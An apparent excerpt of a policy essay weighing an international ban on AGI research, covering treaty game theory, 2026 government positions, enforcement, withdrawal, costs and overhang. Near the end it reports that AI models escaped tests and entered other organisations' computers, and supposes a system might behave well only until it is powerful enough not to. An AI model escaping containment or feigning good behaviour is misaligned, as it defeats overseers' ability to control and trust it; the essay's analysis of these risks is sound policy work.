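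Below about 1,000 chips, AI projects start to become as hard to detect as biological weapons programs. Inspectors would depend on suppliers' records and informants, as they did in Iraq, and could expect to find some projects years late. Theoretical research is even harder to detect because it doesn't require large quantities of any material. As long as a dangerous system still takes tens of thousands of chips, inspectors can leave most of this small-scale work alone and watch for attempts to scale it up. If a few hundred chips became enough, they would have to find the small projects, which no arms control agreement has done reliably.

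## Countries that refuse to join or later withdraw

Inspectors can work only in countries that let them in, and many opponents of a ban think this defeats even a well-written one. They argue that if one capable country stays out, it can build the forbidden system alone, and everyone else will have given up the technology without escaping the danger. Because every government knows this, they say, none will stop first.

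### Two games

Game theorists analyse choices like this by giving each outcome a payoff, a number for how good it is for each player. Suppose two rival countries must each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back, and the payoffs are the following invented numbers. If both hold back, each gets 7. If one country builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, that country gets 10 and the other gets 2. If it loses control, both get 0. If both race, each is equally likely to build it first.

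The table gives the average payoffs for one of the countries.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if the winner is certain to keep control | Payoff if the winner has a 50% chance of keeping control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 7 | 7 |
| Races | Holds back | 10 | 5 |
| Races | Races | 6 | 3 |
| Holds back | Races | 2 | 1 |

If control is certain, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A country that races gets 10 instead of 7 if the rival stops, and 6 instead of 2 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 6, though each would have got 7 if both had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and people who say no country will ever stop usually have something like it in mind.

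At a 50% chance of control, a country should still race if its rival races, because it gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. If the rival holds back, the country should hold back too, because it then gets 7 instead of 5. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them could leave to catch a hare. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

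More generally, let c be the chance that the winner keeps control. Racing alone pays 10c, so the dilemma turns into a stag hunt when c falls below 0.7. A country should then hold back if the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than

4c / (7 − 6c).

A government needs to be 23% sure of its rival if c is 0.3 and 84% sure if c is 0.65. Hostility also raises this threshold. If the government considers a rival's victory worse than losing control, and rates it at −10 instead of 2, the threshold is about 71% even when c is 0.5.

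Inspections help in a stag hunt because they give each side more reason to trust the other. They can also help in a prisoner's dilemma if they expose cheating early enough for the rival to start racing too. The cheating country's payoff is then 6 instead of 10, below the 7 it would get by complying. Sanctions that reduce the payoff from cheating by more than 3 also make cheating worse than complying.

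But a country with a large lead may not want an agreement. If it thinks it has a 90% chance of winning the race and is certain of keeping control, the expected value of racing is 9.2, so it would refuse even a ban that nobody could break. If it thinks the chance of keeping control is only 50%, the expected value falls to 4.6 and it would prefer the ban.

Whether leaders would accept a ban depends heavily on whether they expect the winner of a race to AGI to control what it builds. In Carlsmith's made-up example, a country that rushes ahead creates a 50% chance of extinction. That would put two rivals in a stag hunt, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

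### What governments have said

President Trump talks as if AI were certain to stay under control and America were winning the race to build it. In his September 2026 speech to the United Nations, he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to Roll Call. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said the Department of Justice would keep watch over the technology. Earlier that month, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026), he called the existential threat a "hoax" and said the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. Evidence that developers can't control their models might persuade someone who believes all this, but better inspections wouldn't.

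Some of that evidence comes from governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The heads of the leading companies are worried too. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported it. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November. This is consistent with a stag hunt in which each company would slow down only if the others did, but also with companies calling for restraint because it was good publicity.

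Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington the same week as the UN speech. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue". Trump now calls all AI "super intelligence", so the White House's name for the talks doesn't mean they covered a ban on superintelligence. His use of the term could also make a treaty on superintelligence harder to draft.

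In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

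China's position is less clear. Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, and the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries should "work toward consensus" as the technology advances, according to AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026). Yet China, like the United States, didn't support a call by more than 20 mostly European countries for binding safety measures. Xi has also rebuffed appeals from the American technology industry to slow down, according to *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026). It is unclear from these statements what China would do if the United States offered a joint halt. Under the payoffs above, the country that is behind gains most from such a halt, though its leaders might suspect the country ahead of trying to make its advantage permanent.

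Britain wants a wider agreement, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and the public must be able to trust that AI does good.

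None of the four requirements forbids building superintelligence. The first, read strictly, would come close to a ban, because according to the AI Security Institute's evidence, nobody could yet prove that a superintelligent system met it. But the published outline doesn't specify what happens to a developer who fails. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the compact also needs the United States and China to join.

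The British position has changed quickly. In September a member of the House of Lords asked ministers what talks they were having about international regulation of superintelligent AI. The reply in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described sharing information with other countries but proposed no international rules. Two months later the prime minister warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI improves itself without human control.

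### How many countries must agree

A ban doesn't need every country to join at first, because few can build a frontier model. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. The estimate compares two sites rather than national totals, but Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

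That gap doesn't mean a ban could leave China out. Horinger's chips alone could reach MIRI's training limit in under nine hours and repeat Grok 4's training in about six months. China is also much closer to the United States in models than in chips. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

They also considered an agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced in other countries. They thought the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, but it is unclear how much longer that developer would then need to build superintelligence.

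Enforcement could lengthen that period because a few countries control the supply of advanced chips. Nearly all of those made outside China depend on companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Together with China, those governments could cut off most new supplies to everyone else, so about six governments might be enough to start a ban. But they couldn't remove the chips that other countries already had. As methods improved, smaller stocks of chips would be enough for AGI research, so more governments would have to agree.

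France could become an important holdout. President Emmanuel Macron told the UN that countries should pool their money and computing power to build an open frontier model, so that they wouldn't depend on either superpower (정, 2026, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, a Korean report on the session). If the project succeeded and published the model's weights, every other holdout could use them. But France also organised a Security Council session on the danger of losing control of advanced AI, so its government takes the problem seriously.

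### One country acting alone

Representative Casar's bill would impose a mandatory pause in the United States whether or not there is a treaty. It would also require the new AI department to work with the State Department on international agreements. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that companies in no other industry set safety rules according to their own tolerance for risk.

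That is a good argument against voluntary commitments, but it doesn't answer the objection. A government can regulate a dangerous chemical plant without worrying that a foreign plant will poison its citizens, but a superintelligence built abroad could harm them even if the government bans building one at home.

There are better arguments for the United States halting AGI research before other countries do. It has most of the leading companies and can restrict exports of American chips, so it can slow other countries as well as itself. Its rivals would also catch up more slowly without a leader to copy. If the United States visibly halted, other governments would have some reason to trust its promises.

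If the United States stopped AGI research first, China's response would depend on whether its leaders believe they could control AGI. If they doubt it, they are in a stag hunt and would do better by stopping too, but if they expect to control it, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and would do better by racing, in which case the United States would lose. A US president who stopped first would therefore be betting on Xi's beliefs about AI, which outsiders know very little about.

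President Nixon gave up US biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. The 1972 treaty banning them didn't stop the Soviet Union's secret programme. Nixon could accept the risk because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up advanced AI might have no comparable deterrent.

A unilateral ban in a smaller country would do less. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said Britain has already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacks the electricity and data centres to build it and its copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that the lawyer John Buyers thinks Narayan is overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but is probably not committing a crime.

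A national rule can do little about AI training done in other countries, as the case that came closest to testing this shows. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain for copying its photographs to train an image generator. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain, and dropped that claim.

Some work would leave the United States too, but not all of it could leave quickly. Data centres can't move, and the government could block exports of the chips inside them. Model weights are easier to take abroad, so a ban would have to punish companies for exporting them. Researchers can leave whenever they like, though a government can make it illegal for its citizens to do certain jobs abroad. In October 2022 the United States forbade Americans to help make advanced chips in China without a licence. Within days, ASML, a Dutch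 company, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. A similar rule wouldn't stop the many foreign researchers in American AI laboratories from going home.

A legislature could pass a conditional ban that would take effect only when named rivals adopted an equivalent one. This would keep the country from being the only one to stop, but any of those rivals could block the ban by not adopting its own. MIRI's draft deals with this problem by having the United States and China join together.

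### Non-members and violators

Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join if the United States and China lead. Members would get security benefits and access to computing facilities for permitted uses. Reluctant countries would face export controls on AI chips and on the equipment and materials used to make them, then sanctions or visa bans if necessary.

Denying chips to non-members would work well against most countries, since they can't make advanced ones. It would fail against China, which can, but China would be a founding member. Some chips would also be smuggled to non-members, as they already are to China despite American export controls. A small country would find it harder to hide smuggling on that scale, but it would need fewer chips each year as AI methods improved.

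If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the draft would allow "protective actions" to disrupt the project, including a targeted attack as a last resort. Critics object that a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe could start a war, and some past attacks support this objection. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding its nuclear programme in secret, including work that inspectors later missed. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. The United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, and by September 2026 the two countries were at war, which had greatly reduced shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

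A mistake like the one in 2003 would be easy to make with AI. From the air, a data centre looks the same whether its chips are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one for customers. A government that had expelled inspectors might also be hiding something else, such as military work or corruption. A country considering an attack would have to decide on incomplete evidence, and quickly if it believed the forbidden model was nearly finished.

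Supporters of the draft can reply that racing is dangerous too. Scher and colleagues warn that advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and give countries a reason to strike first. A government that feared its rival was about to win permanent superiority might attack whether or not a treaty allowed it. With a treaty, that government would have inspectors' reports to consult and could try lesser penalties before using force. Attacking a data centre might also do less harm than bombing a reactor, since cutting off the centre's electricity stops the work and releases no radiation.

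Threatening to bomb data centres is a reasonable answer to a small holdout without powerful allies. But no sensible government would bomb a country that could answer with nuclear weapons, so the threat adds little against the United States, China or Russia. Countries that lack both nuclear weapons and a chip industry are the easiest to hold back by other means. If either the United States or China refuses to join, force can't make the ban work.

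### Withdrawal

A country that joined could still leave. The twelve months' notice in MIRI's draft would give other members time to stop chip deliveries and prepare sanctions. But a large member would keep the chips it already had, so China or the United States could expel the inspectors and restart large training runs almost at once.

Countries have left arms agreements when they felt threatened. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have recently left the treaty banning landmines because they fear Russia, which never joined it. A change of government can also lead a country to withdraw. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice, both times under Trump.

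If one superpower left an AI ban, the ban could collapse, because the other would then do better by racing, even in the stag hunt. Drafters could make leaving slower and less attractive by requiring a departing country to shut down its largest groups of chips under supervision before its notice period ended, or by keeping some of each member's chips on other members' territory. Governments would accept such terms reluctantly, since they would still be bound by them if a rival cheated. No clause can force a superpower to honour the terms once it has decided to leave.

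### How long a treaty takes

UN negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, suggest that an agreement to ban AGI research could take many years. Governments had been discussing these weapons for 13 years when a conference in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to start developing rules. Experts now have two years to write a text, and nobody has decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

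An AI ban couldn't wait 13 years, because if training methods become three times as efficient every year, they would be about 1.6 million times as efficient by then. But the Geneva talks are slow partly because they are held under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so any country can delay the rest.

In 1996 the same convention failed to agree on a ban on landmines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and 122 of them signed a ban fourteen months later, in December 1997. They moved fast by going ahead without the United States, Russia and China. That was acceptable because each country that gave up landmines made its own fields safer. A ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would exclude nearly everyone able to build it.

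The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended most nuclear tests in the open air, is a better precedent because the main rivals signed it. Talks on a complete test ban had begun in 1958 but stalled over inspections. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others didn't. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow in July and agreed on a text in ten days, and the treaty took effect in October.

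They managed this by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes without inspectors on the ground. Negotiators on AI could similarly begin with large training runs at known data centres and leave small-scale research for later. A first treaty would still need inspectors, so ten days is optimistic, but two governments that were frightened enough could probably agree on one within months.

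France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1974, and China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, did so until 1980. Radioactive fallout still fell sharply, because the countries responsible for most of it had stopped testing in the atmosphere. An AGI research ban could also delay superintelligence despite a few holdouts if they were far behind and short of chips, but it could not prevent superintelligence forever, because one of them would eventually catch up.

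## What a ban costs, and how it would end

Some critics would oppose a ban even if the United States and China signed it and kept to it, because they think the harms would outweigh the benefits. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft treaty would forgo useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian government. They consider a race to superintelligence worse than all of this. Whether they are right depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a ban would reduce that risk.

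### Medical and scientific gains

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, called a ban on further advances "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, said that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower families' costs. He called AI's benefits tangible and many of its worst dangers speculative. But the benefits of systems nobody has built are speculative too. The tangible ones come from existing systems, which a ban could leave in use.

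The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to quantify the harm of delaying superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including old age. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, the usual comparison.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is roughly how long people would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy as long as

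(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or x is below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33%.

That compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research reduces the danger, his formula says to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after it, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. He sets m₀ at 1 in 40 and m₁ at 1 in 1,400. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, people should launch when it reaches 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, that means waiting about nine years.

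His death rate is too high for short delays. If 170,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people die each day, about 1 in 130 dies each year. At that rate, people should wait until the risk falls to 6%, which takes 20 years. The death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, so the right answer on his assumptions is somewhere between his answer and this one.

Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on an online forum, he says he set aside an analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, and that anyone choosing a date would also need to consider other factors. If future generations count, extinction is far worse and waiting is worth more. The old and the ill have most to lose from a delay, but they may not agree with him. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he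 turns 65, and calls the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Better AI might save fewer lives than Bostrom hopes, because new drugs would still need years of clinical trials. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) says people who make this point should also ask how to make trials faster. Governments could work on that during a ban, and faster trials would get new drugs to patients sooner whether or not AI helped develop them.

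A narrower ban would preserve some of the medical gains. It could exempt specialised tools such as AlphaFold, although general models are now nearly as good at some biological work. A ban only on models well beyond today's would preserve more, since doctors and scientists could keep using the current ones.

### A break-even case

A simple calculation shows how much a ban has to reduce the risk of extinction to be worth the lives it costs. Suppose a ban delays AGI by n years, and AGI would prevent a fraction f of all deaths once its treatments were in use. About 62 million people die each year, so the delay costs n × f × 62 million lives. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion. The ban breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

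n × f × 62 million / 8.2 billion.

The table gives the result for a ten-year ban.

| Share of deaths AGI would prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 620,000 | 0.08 percentage points |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 31 million | 3.8 points |
| 100% | 62 million | 7.6 points |

Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% without a ban, and a ten-year ban would halve it. The ban would lower the risk by five percentage points, and would do more good than harm unless AGI would prevent more than about two thirds of all deaths. If the chance without a ban is only 1%, the same ban would lower it by only half a point, and would do more harm than good if AGI would prevent more than about 7% of deaths.

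Many experts' estimates are in the higher range. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

The calculation counts every death equally. An 85-year-old whom AGI saves from a heart attack might gain five years, while a child who dies in an extinction loses a whole life, so counting years instead of deaths would favour the ban unless AGI also extended life a great deal. Including future generations would also favour the ban, but including other dangers that AGI might reduce, such as engineered pandemics, would count against it. Each further decade of delay loses as many lives as the first, so a permanent ban is much harder to justify than a ten-year one.

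Better estimates of the risk would help. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the American government has long made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could work for an attack on the power grid. It would be less useful for extinction, because nobody would be alive to file a claim and insurers would therefore have no reason to set money aside.

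### Lost investment

In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects, mostly data centres. A ban would stop some of this spending, but it would free the money, electricity and engineers for other uses. It would more immediately harm people who had already invested. When the dot-com boom ended in 2000, American shares lost about $5 trillion over two and a half years, and the recession that followed lasted eight months. An AI ban might do more damage, because it would arrive all at once and lenders have financed many of the data centres.

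Suppose a ban cost 1% of the world's output every year, or about $1.2 trillion. If a life is worth $1 million, which is less than a tenth of the figure American transport officials use, the lives of everyone on Earth are together worth $8,200 trillion. A ten-year ban would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.15 percentage points. If AGI would have doubled the world's output, the ban would cost far more, and it would need to lower the chance of extinction by about 15 percentage points.

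The immediate damage depends heavily on what the ban leaves legal. MIRI's draft lets companies keep running existing models, so most data centres would still have customers. Share prices would fall anyway, because investors bought shares expecting better models.

### Safety research without new models

Castro wants safety research to proceed alongside the development of more capable AI. Bostrom worries about an early ban because, until AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects a "safety windfall", with very fast progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns. He advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying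 it widely.

This requires keeping AGI under control while people study it. As an invented example, suppose developers could build AGI now, but deploying it at once would carry a 50% chance of extinction. Research under a ban reduces that risk by 10% a year, while a single year of studying AGI itself reduces it by 70%. Both routes get the risk down to 15%, but the ban takes about ten years longer. By the table above, avoiding that delay is worth at most 7.6 percentage points of extra risk. The ban is therefore better if the chance of a fatal loss of control during the year of study is above about 9%, or above about 1% if AGI would prevent only a tenth of deaths.

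In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all escaped from tests and got into other organisations' computers. None of them was trying to take over the world, so the incidents don't show how likely a fatal escape is, but they make it hard to be confident that the chance would be below 1%.

Scher and colleagues doubt that AGI would help much with the research. An early AGI might be unable to solve the problem or unwilling to help, and a more capable one would be more dangerous to build. They also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

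A ban would do less harm to safety research if it left current models available, as MIRI's draft does. Researchers still don't understand those models well, so they would have plenty to study for years. After that, they would need either a slightly stronger model or a better theory. The ban could allow one internationally supervised laboratory to train stronger models in small steps, but whichever government had the most influence over the laboratory would gain an advantage.

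### The power to enforce a ban

Enforcing a ban means registering chips, inspecting data centres and, under MIRI's draft, tracking researchers. Bostrom warns that a pause could require "a strong control apparatus" and push the world towards totalitarian government. If the ban exempted national security, AI work would move into the armed forces, where the public would see less of it and someone might use it to stage a coup.

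Powers like these tend to spread. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress made it easier for investigators to obtain business records in terrorism cases. The National Security Agency used this power to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, and the public learned the details only when Edward Snowden leaked them in 2013. But nuclear inspectors have visited reactors around the world for more than sixty years without gaining the power to govern.

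A ban's effect on freedom depends mostly on how many people the government has to watch to enforce it. A limit on large training runs affects a few hundred companies and laboratories. Limits on research extend to thousands or tens of thousands of scientists, whose conversations and unpublished ideas would come under government scrutiny. A ban limited to large data centres is far less of a threat to freedom at first, but without limits on research it might eventually have to cover home computers.

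Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is a greater threat to freedom. If a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence to be controllable. But it is hard to reconcile with their view that developers are unlikely to align superintelligence in time, because a system outside human control would not give anyone that power. Their ban would also leave existing AI running, and that AI is already useful for surveillance.

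A ban should be judged only by how much it changes each risk. If enforcement raised the chance of a lasting dictatorship by two percentage points, and such a dictatorship were half as bad as extinction, the ban would have to reduce the risk of extinction by one more percentage point to make up for it. If a ban made dictatorship less likely, as Scher and colleagues believe, that would be another argument for it.

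### Overhang

Some of the danger a ban removes could come back when it ends. If a ban forbids only large training runs, factories will keep making chips, because people still want to run the models they have. Researchers will keep finding methods that get more from each chip, but can't try them at full size. This unused capacity is the overhang. When the ban ends or fails, a developer can combine the added chips and the new methods in one run, and the next model might be far more capable than any before it. Without a ban, the same progress would have come in smaller steps, giving people time to notice problems with each model before the next one arrived.

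The size of the jump depends on what else the ban restricts. Suppose the computing power available for one run normally doubles every year and methods become three times as efficient, a combined sixfold improvement a year. Suppose also that strict limits would cut these gains to 10% a year for computing power and 30% for methods. After five years, the possible jump would be as follows.

| What the ban limits | Growth in chips | Growth in efficiency | Possible jump | Years of normal progress |
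|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | 32× | 243× | 7,776× | 5 |
| Training runs and chips | 1.6× | 243× | about 390× | 3.3 |
| Training runs and research | 32× | 3.7× | about 120× | 2.7 |
| Training runs, chips and research | 1.6× | 3.7× | about 6× | 1 |

With all three limits, a five-year ban would build up only one year of normal progress. The figures are invented, but they show why a limit on training runs alone leaves the whole problem in place. A ban that slowed chips but not research would also leave a large overhang. The data centre moratorium that Sanders proposed in March 2026 has this weakness. According to *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, it would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including some with a peak load above 20 megawatts. The bill wouldn't stop research into better ways to use existing data centres.

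MIRI's draft limits research, including research on better chips, but lets factories keep making existing kinds. A government that decided to break the treaty could therefore seize a stock of chips. Scher and colleagues also consider dismantling existing chips and chip factories. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. But people would lose the AI they already use, and the treaty would be even harder to win support for. Scher and colleagues keep the chips and rely on inspectors to give warning.

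The jump would probably be smaller than the table suggests. Some of the new methods would fail at full size, and engineers who hadn't run a huge training job for five years would make mistakes. Defenders of a ban can point out that even the full jump would only take AI to where it would have been by then without a ban. The harm would come from getting there suddenly, perhaps in several countries at once and after the ban has collapsed in a crisis.

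An orderly ending would avoid most of this. For instance, if officials raised the training limit sixfold each year, developers would have to work through the overhang at about the pre-ban pace. Officials could also raise the limit more slowly, and stop if a model behaved badly. None of this would help if a superpower withdrew, so limits on chips and research matter most for a ban that might fail.

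### Deciding when to lift the ban

The 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. Officials could use a poll to measure public support, but scientific consensus is harder to judge because someone has to choose which scientists to ask. Employees of AI companies know the systems best, but they also have the most to gain from lifting the ban. Excluding them would leave out much of the relevant expertise.

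A permanent panel could review the evidence, as the UN's climate panel does. That panel first reported in 1990 and didn't call human influence on warming "unequivocal" until 2021, when it had decades of measurements to draw on.

Scher and colleagues suggest more concrete conditions for lifting a ban, including a research field with a years-long record of solving AI control problems, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong protection against misuse, and a single cautious development project under global supervision. They say governments might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. Each condition makes sense, but each one added gives someone another reason to keep the ban. If the treaty's executive council had to agree to lift it, either the United States or China could refuse, and the country that expected to lose a renewed race would be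 tempted to refuse.

The American proposals would end in different ways. Sanders and Casar's bill sets no end to its ban on superintelligence, so Congress would have to repeal the law. Its pause on other advanced AI ends when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, according to Stan. Those conditions are easy to check, but meeting them wouldn't show that AI is safe. A president who liked AI could fill the posts quickly, while a Congress that disliked it could prolong the pause by refusing to fund them. The Senate version of the data centre bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) imposes a moratorium until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI and expressly ends the moratorium. According to the summary, that law must also cover job losses, electricity bills and union labour. A dispute about electricity prices could therefore keep the moratorium in force long after scientists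 were satisfied about safety.

It may be impossible to show that a superintelligence is safe without building one. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos understood the physics well enough to calculate that the explosion wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a trained AI system will behave, and Scher and colleagues expect some of the worst problems to appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a mistake.

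Researchers could still gather evidence by building slightly stronger systems and testing each one against their predictions. This would never prove a system safe, because it might behave well only until it was powerful enough that it no longer had to. The ban can therefore never end if "safely" means with certainty. If it means at low risk, the law should specify how low and who estimates it. Under the assumptions used earlier, Bostrom's rule would allow a launch at a risk of 6% or even 19%, which very few people would call safe.

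Bostrom also worries that a short pause could become a permanent ban through repeated extensions. Each time the pause was due to end, the people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting and extend it again. Whaling shows how this can happen. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling from 1986 and to reconsider by 1990. In 1994 it accepted a cautious method its scientists had devised for setting catch limits, but it never used the method because many members had come to oppose whaling altogether. The moratorium is still in force, though Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

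So a ban without a workable exit can become permanent for some countries and collapse for others. When Japan left the whaling ban, the countries that stayed lost very little, but one superpower leaving an AGI ban could end it for everyone, just when the overhang was largest.

A fixed expiry date has the opposite weakness, because it can end a ban while the reasons for it remain. The 1994 American assault weapons ban expired after ten years because Congress didn't renew it. For an AGI ban, regular reviews with published tests seem better than either extreme. The limit would rise by one step if a stronger system passed, and stay where it was if the system failed. Drafters would have to agree on the tests before anyone knew whom the tests would favour.

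### Resilience instead of a ban

Kapoor and colleagues would instead have governments reform institutions and make society more resilient, or better able to withstand and recover from harm. Making AI systems themselves safe is only one part of their programme. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how slowly people and organisations adapt to it than on its capabilities. They criticise some of the AI industry's opponents for sharing the industry's belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and for relying mainly on slowing AI down.

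Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats AI as a technology like electricity rather than a separate species. Some recent evidence supports their view. When they and their colleagues had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. AI that can't yet do open-ended research is less likely to begin sudden, runaway self-improvement.

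A country can build resilience without its rivals' agreement. If it secures its power grid, it is safer whatever China does. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for work on resilience. The foundation controls OpenAI, whose AGI research a ban would stop, so it has an interest in the alternative. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

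Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks are much cheaper than any defence, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders would win eventually, attackers may have better tools for a while before everyone has repaired their systems. Superintelligence might also invent weapons or methods of manipulation that nobody had thought to prepare for. Resilience depends on people surviving a failure and learning from it, so it can't help if the failure kills everyone.

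The disagreement is therefore about whether AI could overpower human institutions or would have to work through them. If it has to work through them, resilience can deal with most of the danger and a ban is hard to justify. But those slow institutions would also delay new medicines and economic growth, so a ban would sacrifice less in its early years than its opponents say. If AI could overpower institutions, reforming them won't be enough.

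A government can ban AGI research and prepare for AI's risks at the same time. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", and a ban would give hospitals, banks and power companies longer to prepare. They would need to prepare even if the ban worked perfectly, because people already have models that can break into computers.
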